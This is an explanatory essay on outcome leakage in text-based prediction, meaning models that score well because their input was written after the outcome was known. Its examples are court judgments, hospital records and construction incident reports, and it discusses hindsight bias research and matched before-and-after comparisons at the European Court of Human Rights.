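# When predictive accuracy comes from case descriptions written after the decision

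## Decision time, writing time and what an accuracy score measures

In outcome prediction from text, a machine learning model predicts how a case ends from a written description of it. Researchers have built such models for court rulings, for diagnoses and deaths in hospital, and for the fate of proposed software changes. *Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) reviewed 171 papers from the preceding ten years that tried to predict court decisions. Many reported scores above 90%, and one reported 99% accuracy for French courts, meaning that 99% of its predictions were correct.

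Yet hardly anyone uses these systems, and Medvedeva and McBride attribute this to the text that goes into them. Researchers train and test on the texts they can get, which are the ones courts publish, and judges write those after a case is over. Such texts can state the outcome or contain traces of it. A model that picks up the traces will score well on finished cases but may be of little help with an open one.

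### A dismissal claim from filing to judgment

This invented example follows an ordinary claim before the UK Employment Tribunal, which rules on disputes between workers and employers. In March a warehouse firm dismisses a shift supervisor for falsifying time sheets. In May the supervisor files a claim form saying that the hours were real, that the firm owes wages for them, and that the manager wanted to get rid of someone who complained. A lawyer advising the supervisor that week has only this account and whatever papers the supervisor kept. In June the firm responds with a different story. Over the autumn the two sides exchange documents and witness statements, and each adjusts its account to meet the other's. At the hearing in February the manager admits under questioning that nobody interviewed the one colleague who worked those shifts. Three weeks later the judge issues a judgment for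 the supervisor. Its one-page account of the facts includes the sentence "The firm made no attempt to speak to the only witness." It leaves out a quarrel over a parking space, which took up half the claim form, because the quarrel has no bearing on the legal test.

No lawyer could have read that sentence in May. The fact came out in February, and the judge wrote the sentence after the tribunal had reached its decision. A model trained on judgments has only the finished text, without the claim form, the response or the witness statements, which British researchers can rarely obtain. Medvedeva and McBride describe the same process in general terms: one side answers the other's account, witnesses depart from their earlier statements, and the court settles the disputed facts and keeps those that bear on the rules it thinks relevant. The "facts" in a judgment may therefore differ in substance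 as well as in form from anything in the file a month earlier.

*Decision time* is the moment when someone would need the prediction for it to be useful. For the supervisor that is May, before spending money on the claim, and for the firm it may be January, when there is a settlement offer to consider. *Decision-time input* is only the information that existed at that moment and that the intended user could obtain. The judgment is *post-hoc text*, meaning text written or edited after the outcome was known. *Outcome leakage*, which some authors call label leakage, occurs when a model's input contains information about the outcome that would not be available at decision time. An *outcome cue* is the word, phrase, code or detail that gives the outcome away. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, give a direct example, a judge writing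 that a claim "succeeds" or "fails". They also list indirect cues, such as a remark that a party "failed to establish" an allegation.

The information available at decision time depends on the user as well as the case. Medvedeva and McBride give several examples. Someone thinking of applying to the European Court of Human Rights has a personal account of events and perhaps some rulings from courts at home, usually in that country's language. A large law firm has its own written submissions. A test that is fair for the firm can therefore be worthless for the applicant, who doesn't have those submissions.

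A lawsuit can also have many decision times. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, treated every document in 102,721 American civil cases as a point at which somebody might want a forecast, so a case with ten documents yields ten forecasts. At each point, their model used only the record so far to predict a win for the plaintiff, a loss or a settlement. It was right 61% of the time. Plaintiffs lost 44% of the cases in the sample, so always predicting a loss would have been right about 44% of the time.

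### When a text is a fair input

The general definition of leakage is older than most of the legal work. *Leakage in Data Mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012) defines it as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available to mine from". For forecasts, practitioners interpret "legitimately" through the "no time machine" rule, which allows a model to use only what its user could have known when the forecast was made.

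The same document can be a fair input for one prediction and not for another. When a hospital stay ends, a doctor writes a discharge summary covering the diagnosis, the treatment and any plan for afterwards. If the hospital wants to predict which patients will be back within a month, the summary is a fair input, because the prediction is made as the patient goes home and the summary exists by then. It is not a fair input for predicting which patients will die during the stay, because the doctor writes it after the patient has died or gone home, so a model with access to it already has the outcome.

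The date that counts is the date of writing. A note about a patient's first day is still post-hoc text if the doctor finished it in the second week. Even the readmission model is in trouble if doctors complete their summaries four days late and the hospital wants to book a nurse's visit for day one. (Diagnosis codes, which hospitals commonly assign after the patient has left, raise the same difficulty.)

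The rule also applies to information from outside the case's own text. Lera and colleagues dropped the filing that recorded how a lawsuit ended, along with everything filed on or after its date. Their model also used the win rates of the judge and the law firms, and the outcomes of similar lawsuits, all taken from cases resolved before the lawsuit began. A judge's win rate over the whole dataset would have included the ruling the model was trying to forecast, as well as later rulings. The researchers also trained the model on the 80% of cases that began earliest and tested it on the rest.

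Some leaks come from how a researcher cuts the record. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, describe a common one in models that warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researcher takes each sepsis patient's record from admission to the onset of sepsis, and every other patient's record from admission to discharge. Events typical of the last days in hospital, such as coming off a ventilator, then appear mostly in the records of patients without sepsis. The model can therefore tell the groups apart by how much of the hospital stay each record covers, even though every entry is accurate and correctly dated.

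Lasko and colleagues add a case that satisfies the no-time-machine rule. Fever and a racing heart may appear in the record before anyone formally labels the patient septic, so a model is allowed to use them. By then, though, the sepsis may be obvious to the clinicians, and a warning would help them little. The rule excludes information that comes too late, but a researcher can still choose a decision time at which nobody needs the help.

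Even a model that uses only information available at decision time may not answer its user's question. A 1997 model, which Lasko and colleagues discuss at length, estimated the risk of death for hospital patients with pneumonia. It was meant to identify patients whom doctors could safely send home, but its data came from patients who received the usual inpatient care. Patients with asthma did well in the data, probably because doctors were quicker to put them in intensive care. At home they would have done worse than others. Nothing leaked, since a doctor knows about asthma on the first day. The model's estimates were sound for patients who received hospital care, but its users wanted to know how patients would fare without it.

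### Identification, categorisation and forecasting

Similarly, the data in much legal research can be used to answer a different question from the one in the title. Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2022), in *Rethinking the Field of Automatic Prediction of Court Decisions*, divide the field into three tasks that had all been called "prediction".

*Identification* means finding a stated outcome in a text. For example, a scholar who wants to know how often Dutch courts evict tenants may have thousands of judgments but no table of results, and so must find the outcome in each judgment. Medvedeva, Dam and colleagues (2021), in *Automatically Identifying Eviction Cases and Outcomes Within Case Law of Dutch Courts*, first searched for words such as "eviction" and "leave" in the part of the judgment that holds the decision. This got 86% of the outcomes right, but it misread about a third of the cases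 in which the tenant stayed, because a judge may write that eviction is not necessary. A classifier trained on the last 2,500 characters of each judgment got 92% right on a test set. Leakage is not a concern in this task, because the classifier is meant to find the outcome in the text.

*Categorisation* means sorting decided cases by outcome, using their text with the verdict removed. It has no practical value for predicting those outcomes, because anyone can look them up. It can still be useful for research. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021) suggest in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* that it can help identify the factors and arguments that influence a court.

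*Forecasting* means predicting an outcome from material that predates it. For her doctoral thesis, *Identification, Categorisation and Forecasting of Court Decisions* (2022), Medvedeva built a public website that forecasts decisions of the European Court of Human Rights from information available years before the verdict.

Researchers who do categorisation often call it prediction, and some do so on purpose. Strickson and De La Iglesia's *Legal Judgement Prediction for UK Courts* defines the task as predicting the outcome "given only the case document", which for a decided case is the judgment. *The CLC-UKET Dataset* (2024), a benchmark built from Employment Tribunal decisions, explicitly defends the word on the grounds that the researchers deliberately removed explicit information about outcomes, keeping only the facts and the claims, and that the legal experts who competed with the models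 had no more information than that.

That is a good answer to the charge of identification, but the other distinction still applies, because the facts in the benchmark are the judges' own summaries of what the parties said before or during the hearing. Watson and colleagues later worked with a claim-by-claim variant of the same dataset, in which the instructions for summarising the facts were designed to exclude statements of the outcome. They had legal experts look for language that revealed the outcome, and at least one of two annotators found some in 289 of 1,128 test claims (26%).

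Medvedeva and McBride think the dispute over "predict" is about more than vocabulary. Machine-learning researchers use the word for any assignment of a label, while lawyers use it for the future, and a lawyer who wants the result of a decided case can look it up. Of the 171 papers in Medvedeva and McBride's review, 12 (about 7%) had data suitable for forecasting. They could not tell for three more, because the data were private. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (2024), a review that uses their count, stresses that accuracy is much lower in the few studies that attempt forecasting. Among the suitable papers that worked from text, only one exceeded 70% accuracy, reaching 75%. One that used plaintiffs' claims reached 67%, and another that used complaints reached 61%.

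### What the scores measure

Accuracy makes a model look better than it is when one outcome is common, so researchers often report two other measures. *Macro-F1*, which ranges from 0 to 1, averages a score for each class with equal weight, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The score for each class is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cases given the class's label that belong to the class) and recall (the share of cases in the class that are given its label).

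*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Accuracy and macro-F1 can differ widely. In the employment claims that Watson and colleagues studied, claimants won 39.5% and lost 48.8%, and the remaining 11.7% ended some other way. A program that always answered "loss" would have an accuracy of 48.8%. Its F1 would be 0.66 on losses (precision 0.488, recall 1) and 0 on the other two classes, so its macro-F1, the average of the three, would be 0.22.

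All these measures compare guesses with outcomes, so they are calculated the same way whether the input comes from judgments or claim forms. Comparing the 99% for French courts with the 61% for complaints does little to show the effect of the input, since the courts, cases and models also differ. A *matched comparison* shows it better by testing the same models on the same cases twice, once with post-hoc text and once with decision-time input. The difference between the two results is the *score gap*.

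### Taking a score gap apart

Suppose that a model with decision-time input gets 65% of cases right, which is in the range that the genuine forecasting studies report. Suppose also that 40% of the post-hoc texts contain an outcome cue, that the cue points the right way 95% of the time, and that the model follows it whenever it is there. On the other 60% of texts the model does as well as before. The measured score on post-hoc text is then

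0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.38 + 0.39 = 0.77.

The model has gained 12 points, and not one of them would be there in May, when the supervisor needs advice.

Post-hoc text has something else in it, however. The manager's admission at the hearing was evidence. It came out before the ruling, and it would have improved any honest forecast made that evening. Suppose evidence of this sort lifts accuracy on cue-free texts from 65% to 70%. The score becomes

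0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.38 + 0.42 = 0.80.

The gap is now 15 points. A post-hoc text with every cue removed and all the evidence left in would give 70%, so 5 points come from later evidence and the other 10 from leakage. In symbols, let *a* be the accuracy at decision time, *b* the accuracy on cue-free post-hoc text, *q* the share of texts with a cue and *c* the reliability of the cue. Then

gap = (*b* − *a*) + *q* × (*c* − *b*),

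with later evidence in the first term and leakage in the second. The split depends on taking the evidence first. If the cues go in first, they account for 12 points and the evidence for 3, because evidence adds nothing where a cue has already settled the answer. The evidence-first order is the more useful one, since it sets the measured score against what a clean text would have given.

A matched comparison gives *a* and the final score but not *b*, *q* or *c*, and very different values of these three can produce the same gap. In each row below, accuracy at decision time is 65% and the cue is 95% reliable.

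| Accuracy on cue-free post-hoc text | Share of texts with a cue | Measured score | Points from later evidence | Points from leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 80% | 15 | 0 |
| 70% | 40% | 80% | 5 | 10 |
| 65% | 50% | 80% | 0 | 15 |

Someone who knows only that the score fell from 80% to 65% cannot tell which row is correct. Watson and colleagues raise this difficulty about the European Court of Human Rights, where models did worse on the court's early case summaries than on its judgments. The early summaries lack the cues, but they may also lack information that the court properly relied on in its ruling.

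Outside evidence can narrow the range. If the share of texts with a cue were 26%, as the experts found in the employment claims, leakage in the middle row would fall from 10 points to about 6. Lera and colleagues provide some evidence about the other term. After they adjusted for case length, their forecasts did not become more certain as the record grew, which suggests that later filings may add less than expected. This evidence is weak because certainty is not accuracy and a court file may not record what a witness concedes at a hearing.

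The calculations also assume that cues fall evenly on easy and hard cases, and there is no particular reason why they should. Cases differ a great deal in difficulty. When the model of Lera and colleagues gave a win or a loss more than 90% probability, it was right 95–97% of the time, compared with 61% overall. In the first calculation, which left out later evidence, suppose that judges use giveaway phrases mostly in one-sided cases. Say a model with decision-time input would get 80% of the cases with such phrases right and 55% of the rest, which still averages 65%. With the cues, the score rises to 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 71%. The gap is 6 points, compared with 12 when equally common and equally reliable phrases were spread evenly.

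The 65% is the score of a model trained on decision-time input. A model trained on judgments may score lower than that in use, because it has learned to rely on signals that an open case does not contain.

Suppose, as an extreme example, that claimants won 50 of 100 decided cases, and that the judge wrote "failed to establish" in 40 of the losses and none of the wins. A model could learn to predict a loss when the phrase appears and a win when it doesn't. It would get 40 losses and all 50 wins right, which is 90% accuracy. If a lawyer then gave it pending cases, the phrase would never appear, because no judge has written about them yet. The model would treat its absence as evidence for the claimant and predict a win every time. With the same balance of outcomes, it would be right half the time, 15 points below the model trained without the text of judgments.

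Real models combine many signals, and most would fall somewhere between that 50% and the 65%. Exactly where has to be measured, and testing on more judgments cannot do that. Medvedeva and McBride do not object to training on judgments, which may even improve a system, but they require that the test always use data that someone could have had before the decision.

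## How knowing the outcome changes what people write

Someone writing an accident report knows who got hurt and how badly, and usually has some idea why. Judges and doctors also write with the outcome in mind, but its influence is easiest to see in accident and incident reports, because the writer's job is to explain the outcome. Researchers have nevertheless trained models on such reports to predict how serious an injury was or which part of the body it affected.

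### Five ways an outcome gets into a report

In an invented example, a foreman on a building site writes in the site diary at seven in the morning, "Two fitters grinding brackets on level 3. Windy. Cable across the walkway. Steel delivery at ten." At half past nine one of the fitters gets a splinter of metal in the eye, and that afternoon the safety officer writes an incident report. The diary entry is decision-time input for anyone who might have prevented the injury, and the report is post-hoc text.

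The simplest kind of leak is a description that states the outcome. The diary entry reads "Two fitters grinding brackets", while the report is titled "Foreign body in eye while grinding". A model asked to predict the injured body part only needs to find the word "eye", so it is identifying the body part rather than predicting it. The safety officer has done nothing wrong, since a report that left out the injury would be useless.

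The safety officer also leaves things out. The diary's "Windy. Cable across the walkway. Steel delivery at ten" becomes "Strong wind across the work area". The wind may have carried the splinter, so it stays. Nobody tripped over the cable, so it goes. If the fitter had tripped, the officer would have kept the cable and dropped the wind. Every remaining detail is true and was visible at seven o'clock, but the choice of details depends on the outcome, and deleting the word "eye" does nothing about that. (Judges choose among facts in much the same way.)

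Knowing the outcome also leads people to replace descriptions that were uncertain at the time with definite ones. The first-aider's note from 9:35 reads "Sore eye, dust or maybe welding flash", and by the afternoon this has become "metal particle in eye". In a hospital, "chest pain", which has many possible causes, becomes "pain from a dissection" after a scan finds a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Doctors who rewrite a patient's history after the diagnosis can do this without noticing. Knowing the outcome can also affect what people see. According to PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, radiologists who know what happened to a patient interpret chest X-rays differently from radiologists who don't, partly because the criteria for heart failure and pneumonia are ambiguous.

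Some entries describe what people did because of the outcome. Before the injury, the entry reads "Visors in the store". Afterwards, it reads "Fitter taken to hospital. Grinding stopped. Visors issued to all crews." Such entries are especially damaging when the label is based on the response. If a firm grades severity by the medical care a worker needed, "taken to hospital" is nearly the label. Similarly, after a cloud outage, a line in the incident log about engineers undoing last night's update reveals the cause to any model that has to predict it.

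When nothing goes wrong, nobody writes a report. On Monday the same fitters ground the same kind of brackets in the same wind. The diary entry ends "No incidents", and the incident database contains nothing for that day. The existence of a report is therefore a clue to the outcome. A model trained on the database can learn what grinding injuries look like, but not how often grinding leads to one. The database may also miss minor injuries, because a fitter who rinses out a bit of dust and carries on may never tell the safety officer.

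### Experiments on hindsight

A safety officer can see that the word "eye" reveals the injury. Leaving the cable out of the description is harder to notice, because that choice depends on what seems relevant to someone who knows the outcome. Psychologists have studied this as *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see an event as more likely or more foreseeable after learning that it happened.

Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, gave students accounts, each about 150 words long, of events they were unlikely to know: a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two psychotherapy cases. One group read only the account. Four other groups read the same account with a final sentence that presented a different one of four possible endings as true, so three of these groups read an ending that had not happened.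 All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, in light of the account.

Fischhoff ran this experiment six times with 80 to 100 students each time, which gave 24 comparisons. In all 24, students told of an ending thought it more likely than students who were not, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In one run, students who knew no ending gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while those told the British had won gave it 57.2%. On average, being told of an ending roughly doubled the odds students gave it, which would turn a 25% chance into 40%. The effect on the odds was greater for endings that had seemed unlikely. That is worrying for accident reports, since a serious accident is unlikely on any given day.

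The students also rated each fact's relevance to the ending on a seven-point scale. One fact was that the British officers learned caution only after sharp defeats. In the run for which Fischhoff gives these ratings, its average was 5.78 among students told that the British won, 4.11 among those told that the Gurkhas won, and 4.28 among those not told the outcome. Similarly, the safety officer's cable looked like a hazard at seven o'clock but like clutter by the afternoon.

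Fischhoff considers the defence that the students could legitimately learn from the outcome, since someone who learns that the Gurkhas won has some reason to think they were stronger than they looked. But this doesn't explain the second experiment, in which 80 other students were told an ending and asked to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates for that ending were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who had not been told. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of uninformed students elsewhere, and those who had been told an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who had not. A firm should therefore not expect too much from instructing its safety officers to describe the morning as it looked at seven o'clock.

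Later studies support a modest effect, though some replications failed. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment from Fischhoff (1975) with 890 people and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. A public atlas of replications lists two other attempts to repeat Fischhoff (1975), from 2024 and 2025, and classes both as failures. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, had earlier pooled 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 (about 0.35 standard deviations), which they called small.

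The effect can be much larger where professionals judge each other's work. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, took 21 real cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong. They wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the patient recovered or was permanently harmed. They split the cases at random into two sets and asked 112 practising anaesthetists, who did not know the study's purpose, to rate the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

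Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points. The severity of the injury significantly affected the ratings in 15 of the 21 pairs, although the care was the same in both versions.

Knowing the outcome can distort labels as well as text. Suppose a hospital trains a model to spot substandard care, using ratings by reviewers who knew how each patient fared. The model could score well by detecting bad outcomes, because those outcomes influenced the ratings. Removing every outcome cue from the text would lower the model's score but leave the ratings just as distorted.

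### From judgment to text

These experiments measured opinions, but a model learns from what people write. In *I knew it all along*, von der Beck (2018) tested whether hindsight bias carries over from people's opinions into their writing. She gave 176 people the same eleven short newspaper pieces about a fictional dam in Spain and told some of them that the dam had later collapsed. Each participant wrote a Wikipedia-style article, alone or with others, under guidelines like Wikipedia's, which require a neutral point of view and verifiable facts.

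Three raters who did not know which writers had heard about the collapse scored how strongly each article suggested that a disaster was likely, inevitable and foreseeable, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). Articles by writers who knew of the collapse averaged 2.49 and the others 1.92, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Both averages were below the scale's midpoint of 3. Writing together rather than alone made no significant difference.

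Wikipedia articles show how this can happen with only true, old information. An earlier comparison that von der Beck builds on found the pattern in only a few articles, all about disasters. One was the article on the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, which an earthquake and tsunami wrecked in March 2011. The version from eight weeks after the accident pointed towards a disaster much more strongly than the version from just before it, mainly because editors had added facts already known before the accident, such as the risks of that type of reactor. A researcher who checked each added fact against the no-time-machine rule would accept them all, because they were available in February 2011, even though nobody had thought them worth including then.

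The slant also affects readers' judgments. Von der Beck had 446 people in six countries read one of the two versions, and those who read the later one rated the accident 1.2 points more likely on an 11-point scale. Researchers who ask people to label text written after the outcome, or to make predictions from it for comparison with a model, may get answers with the same slant.

Von der Beck also found, in two studies, that a plausible guess about what had happened produced about as much hindsight bias as definite knowledge. This makes it harder to choose a safe cut-off date for incident records. An engineer who suspects a faulty update may describe an outage in those terms hours before anyone confirms the cause, and a researcher who keeps everything written before the confirmation would include that description.

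### Models trained on accident reports

Baker, Hallowell and Tixier (2019), in *Automatically Learning Construction Injury Precursors from Text*, used more than 90,000 incident reports from a global company in the oil and gas sector, covering the early 2000s to 2018. Hundreds of employees had written them after the incidents. A report could include a title, a description, location details and a statement of the root cause. The researchers trained models on all four to predict the type of incident, the type of injury, the body part injured and the severity, measured by the medical care the worker needed.

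The best models reached macro-F1 scores between 0.72 and 0.87, and the score for eye injuries was 0.97. For eye injuries, the phrases one neural network relied on most included "in the eye" and "his eye". Some phrases the models used did describe hazards that were visible beforehand, such as "trip hazard", "blocked by" and "speeding in car park", which the study was meant to find. But Baker and colleagues write that the models tend to "cheat" by using the parts of a report that give the outcome.

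A simple method that weighs individual words and short phrases matched or beat the neural networks on every outcome except body part. Almost all of its ten strongest phrases for each outcome were about the outcome itself. Baker and colleagues suggest that it may have done well partly because it was better at finding outcomes already stated in the text. If so, ranking models on text written after the outcome was known may be of little help in choosing the best one for forecasting injuries.

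The researchers acknowledge that prediction was not their focus and that anyone who wanted to use the models on a site would first have to write a description of the working conditions. Such a description would resemble the foreman's diary, but the models were trained on the safety officer's reports.

### Restricting the input to what was visible beforehand

A model that uses no text can still have the outcome among its inputs. Baker and colleagues looked at five earlier studies that predicted the results of construction accidents from descriptions of the work, and found that all but their own group's 2016 study used outcomes as inputs. One of the other four predicted whether an accident was fatal, and its inputs included "falling from roof" and "structure collapse".

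The group's method reduces each report to a list of *attributes*, basic features of the work that someone could observe before an accident, such as a ladder, wind, welding or a slippery surface. In *AI-based Prediction of Independent Construction Safety Outcomes from Universal Attributes* (2019), the same three researchers applied it to the same collection of reports. Software built on hand-written rules checked each report for 80 attributes, and the resulting list was the models' only input. In the 2016 study, the software had also extracted the outcomes, so a quirk of the software could have linked attributes to outcomes. For the 2019 study, the outcomes came from separate fields that safety professionals had filled in.

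The two 2019 papers have the same number of cases in each class and identical scores for random guessing, so they appear to share their test sets. Each score below is the best model's macro-F1.

| Outcome to predict | Full text of the report | 80 attributes only | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of incident | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Type of injury | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Body part | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
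| Severity | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

The drop is between 0.24 and 0.49, and it is largest for the body part, which a report will usually name. Attributes alone gave a score of 0.83 for eye injuries, since grinding and flying particles endanger eyes whether or not anyone gets hurt. For hand injuries they gave 0.20, about the same as random guessing (0.19), while the full text gave 0.82. The attributes did not distinguish accidents that would injure a hand from the others, and the models that read the full text could do so because someone had written down which part was hurt.

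The drop does not come from a matched comparison, since neither paper includes one and the models differ between the papers. Part of the drop has nothing to do with leakage, because a list of 80 attributes leaves out legitimate detail and the software makes mistakes.

Using reports written after the accident also causes an error in the other direction. Baker and colleagues give the example "worker tripped on a cable when carrying a 2x4 to his truck". From this the software lists a cable, lumber, a light vehicle and an object on the floor, inferring the last from the word "tripped". Anyone could have seen the object beforehand, but it got into the data because of the accident. "Object on the floor" is also one of the attributes that best predict slips, trips and falls. On the invented site, the cable across the walkway would be missing from Tuesday's data because the injury was to an eye.

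Other attributes are judgments about the worker, such as "improper procedure/inattention" and "improper body position". The anaesthetists' ratings suggest that such judgments could easily change with the injury. The attribute scores are probably higher than the same models would achieve with a checklist that a foreman filled in before work started, because the foreman would tick every attribute present and the models learned from lists that somebody had already narrowed down to the ones that mattered.

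Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their models predict what an accident will be like, assuming one happens. They argue that this is probably more useful than predicting the chance of an accident, because a crew that knows which injury to expect can protect itself however likely the accident is. That is reasonable for choosing gloves or goggles, but it is less help to a manager who has to decide which of ten jobs needs a second supervisor. The researchers say a model for that purpose would need records of work that went well, perhaps from site diaries or daily plans.

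They mention a study by Poh and colleagues that came closer. It used 13 indicators from monthly site inspections to forecast no accident, a minor accident or a major one. The inspections took place before the accidents, and the forecasts also covered sites where nothing happened. The attribute method could work in the same way. *Safer Together* (2023), a follow-up to the attribute studies, notes that people can record attributes on site as the work goes on. If crews did this every day, whether or not there was an accident, they would produce decision-time input without anyone cleaning up a report.

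## Court judgments: facts written by the judge who decided

A judge who writes up a case is justifying their own decision, whereas a safety officer who writes up an accident is explaining something that happened to someone else. The losing side may also challenge the judgment in a higher court. Most research on predicting court rulings nevertheless uses judgments as input, including the 2016 study that brought the idea to public attention.

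### The Strasbourg study of 2016

The European Court of Human Rights rules on complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, trained models to classify cases by whether the court had found a violation, using the text of each case. The 584 cases concerned the Convention's articles on inhuman treatment, fair trials, and private and family life. The court had found a violation in half the cases under each article, so guessing would get 50% right.

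The researchers removed the part of each judgment that announces the outcome and counted short word sequences in the rest. They then grouped sequences that tend to appear in the same cases into 30 topics. A support vector machine (SVM), a standard method that learns a weight for each sequence or topic, classified the cases. It did best with the topics plus the section headed "The circumstances of the case", which recounts the events behind the complaint, and got 79% right on average.

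University College London announced that an AI method had predicted the court's decisions, and the UK Human Rights Blog ran the story in 2017 under the headline *Computer algorithm predicts most Strasbourg judgments*. Aletras and colleagues had been more careful, calling the published judgments they used a crude proxy for applications and briefs (the parties' written arguments), which they could not access. They acknowledged that the court writes its own account of the circumstances, which might be "tailor-made to fit a specific preferred outcome". They thought the risk was modest because the court mostly takes the facts from national courts, has to appear impartial, and seldom faces a dispute about what happened.

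Pasquale and Cashwell (2018) criticised the study in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*. Medvedeva and McBride credit them with objecting early on that a test on judgments uses an account of the facts that nobody had before the decision.

The objection also weakens the paper's evidence for legal realism, the view that judges respond mainly to the facts of a case and less to legal rules. Aletras and colleagues saw some support for this view because the circumstances section predicted rulings better than the section with the legal arguments, by about 76% to 62%. But a judge who decided purely by the rules and then wrote up the facts that made those rules apply would produce the same result. The comparison was also uneven, because 360 of the 584 cases had no legal section in the data. The researchers attribute this to cases the court ruled inadmissible, which count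 as non-violations. But the set had only 292 non-violations, so at least 68 of the missing sections need another explanation.

According to Medvedeva and colleagues, the text extraction also failed to remove from the training text some of the court's arguments that referred to the outcome, which made the results too optimistic. With this error corrected, their later model averaged 75% accuracy across nine articles.

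The 2016 test has two other limits as a guide for prospective applicants. The researchers tested on a random tenth of the cases at a time, so a model could be trained on later rulings and tested on earlier ones. They could also use only cases that had passed the court's initial screening. In 2015 the court gave 891 judgments on the merits and rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications, most of them in single-judge decisions.

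### What a facts section gives away

The newsletter AI Snake Oil objects more bluntly that researchers often predict verdicts from text containing the final judgment, which it calls "a blatant example of leakage". One reader replied that the leakage is subtler, because the facts section itself leans towards the verdict.

Medvedeva and McBride found that researchers usually use the facts section of a judgment as input and only sometimes add the court's reasoning. The facts section normally doesn't state who won, although Watson and colleagues found exceptions in the employment claims they studied. Even when the section doesn't state the outcome, the judge's choice of facts can still depend on the ruling. Medvedeva and McBride quote a description of such texts as "written by the decision-makers themselves and tailored for consistency with the decision".

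Suppose a prisoner complains about an overcrowded cell. If the court finds a violation, its account of the facts will probably include the floor space per inmate and the number of months the prisoner spent there. If it finds none, the account is more likely to mention that the prisoner could leave the cell for most of the day. Both details are true and neither states the verdict, but a model trained on a few hundred such judgments could learn to associate time outside the cell with the prisoner losing. The prisoner's own application might omit that detail whatever the eventual ruling, since the prisoner has no reason to bring it up.

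In *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction*, Valvoda, Cotterell and Teufel (2022) describe legal facts as the judge's account of what happened, but also call them the only input known before a court processes the case. For that reason they did not give their models the applicant's claims, which come from lawyers. In a real case, however, the lawyer knows before the judgment which articles the application invokes, but not how the judge will describe the facts.

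Their results also show that a model may score well on such text without being able to tell which complaints will succeed. A standard model scored 75 out of 100 (on F1) at identifying the articles that the court found violated, but 10 at identifying those that the applicant had invoked without success, slightly worse than random guessing at 11. Plausibly, the model had learned to recognise what a case was about, such as prison conditions, but much less about whether the complaint would succeed.

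### The same cases before and after judgment

To measure how much the judge's account helps prediction, researchers need an earlier account of the same case, which courts rarely publish. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg publishes one for some cases. After an application passes the first checks, the court may send the government a summary of the facts as the applicant describes them, with questions to answer. It does this for roughly 15–20% of applications, often years before it rules, and publishes the document as a *communicated case*. In 2014, for example, it asked Hungary whether cramped prison conditions had amounted to inhuman or degrading treatment.

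In their 2021 study of pending applications, Medvedeva and colleagues used these documents for a matched comparison. They linked each communicated case to its eventual ruling by application number. They trained and tested the same models twice on the same cases, once with the communicated case and once with the facts section of the ruling. The models predicted whether the court found a violation of at least one article. Cases the court had rejected as inadmissible on their merits counted as non-violations. Where the court had merged or split applications, the researchers kept one document of each kind. Each test used one year's rulings. The training cases came from earlier years, and the researchers removed older violation cases until the two outcomes were equally common.

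The study tested three models that earlier researchers had used on judgments. The SVM weighs sequences of one to five words and can use a text of any length. The other two, H-BERT and LEGAL-BERT, are neural networks built on a model already trained on a large collection of legal texts. LEGAL-BERT can use only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and H-BERT can use up to 1,024 from the first eight facts. The scores below are macro-F1, and "early" means the communicated case.

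| Year of ruling | Training cases | SVM, judgment | SVM, early | H-BERT, judgment | H-BERT, early | LEGAL-BERT, judgment | LEGAL-BERT, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 640 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 2017 | 976 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 2018 | 1,386 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 2019 | 1,806 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
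| 2020 | 2,264 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

From 2016 to 2019, every model scored higher on the judgments than in forecasting, by between 0.11 and 0.30. Later papers tend to quote H-BERT's 2019 result, 0.92 on the judgments and 0.64 in forecasting. The forecasts for 2018 and 2019 had an accuracy of 61–68%. Always answering "violation" would have been right about 60% of the time in 2018 and 58% in 2019.

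The neural networks beat the SVM on judgments in all four of those years, but the advantage did not carry over to the early documents, where LEGAL-BERT came last every time. Someone who chose a model by its score on the 2018 judgments would have picked the worst forecaster of the three. The forecasts did not improve between the first test and the last, even though the number of training cases more than tripled.

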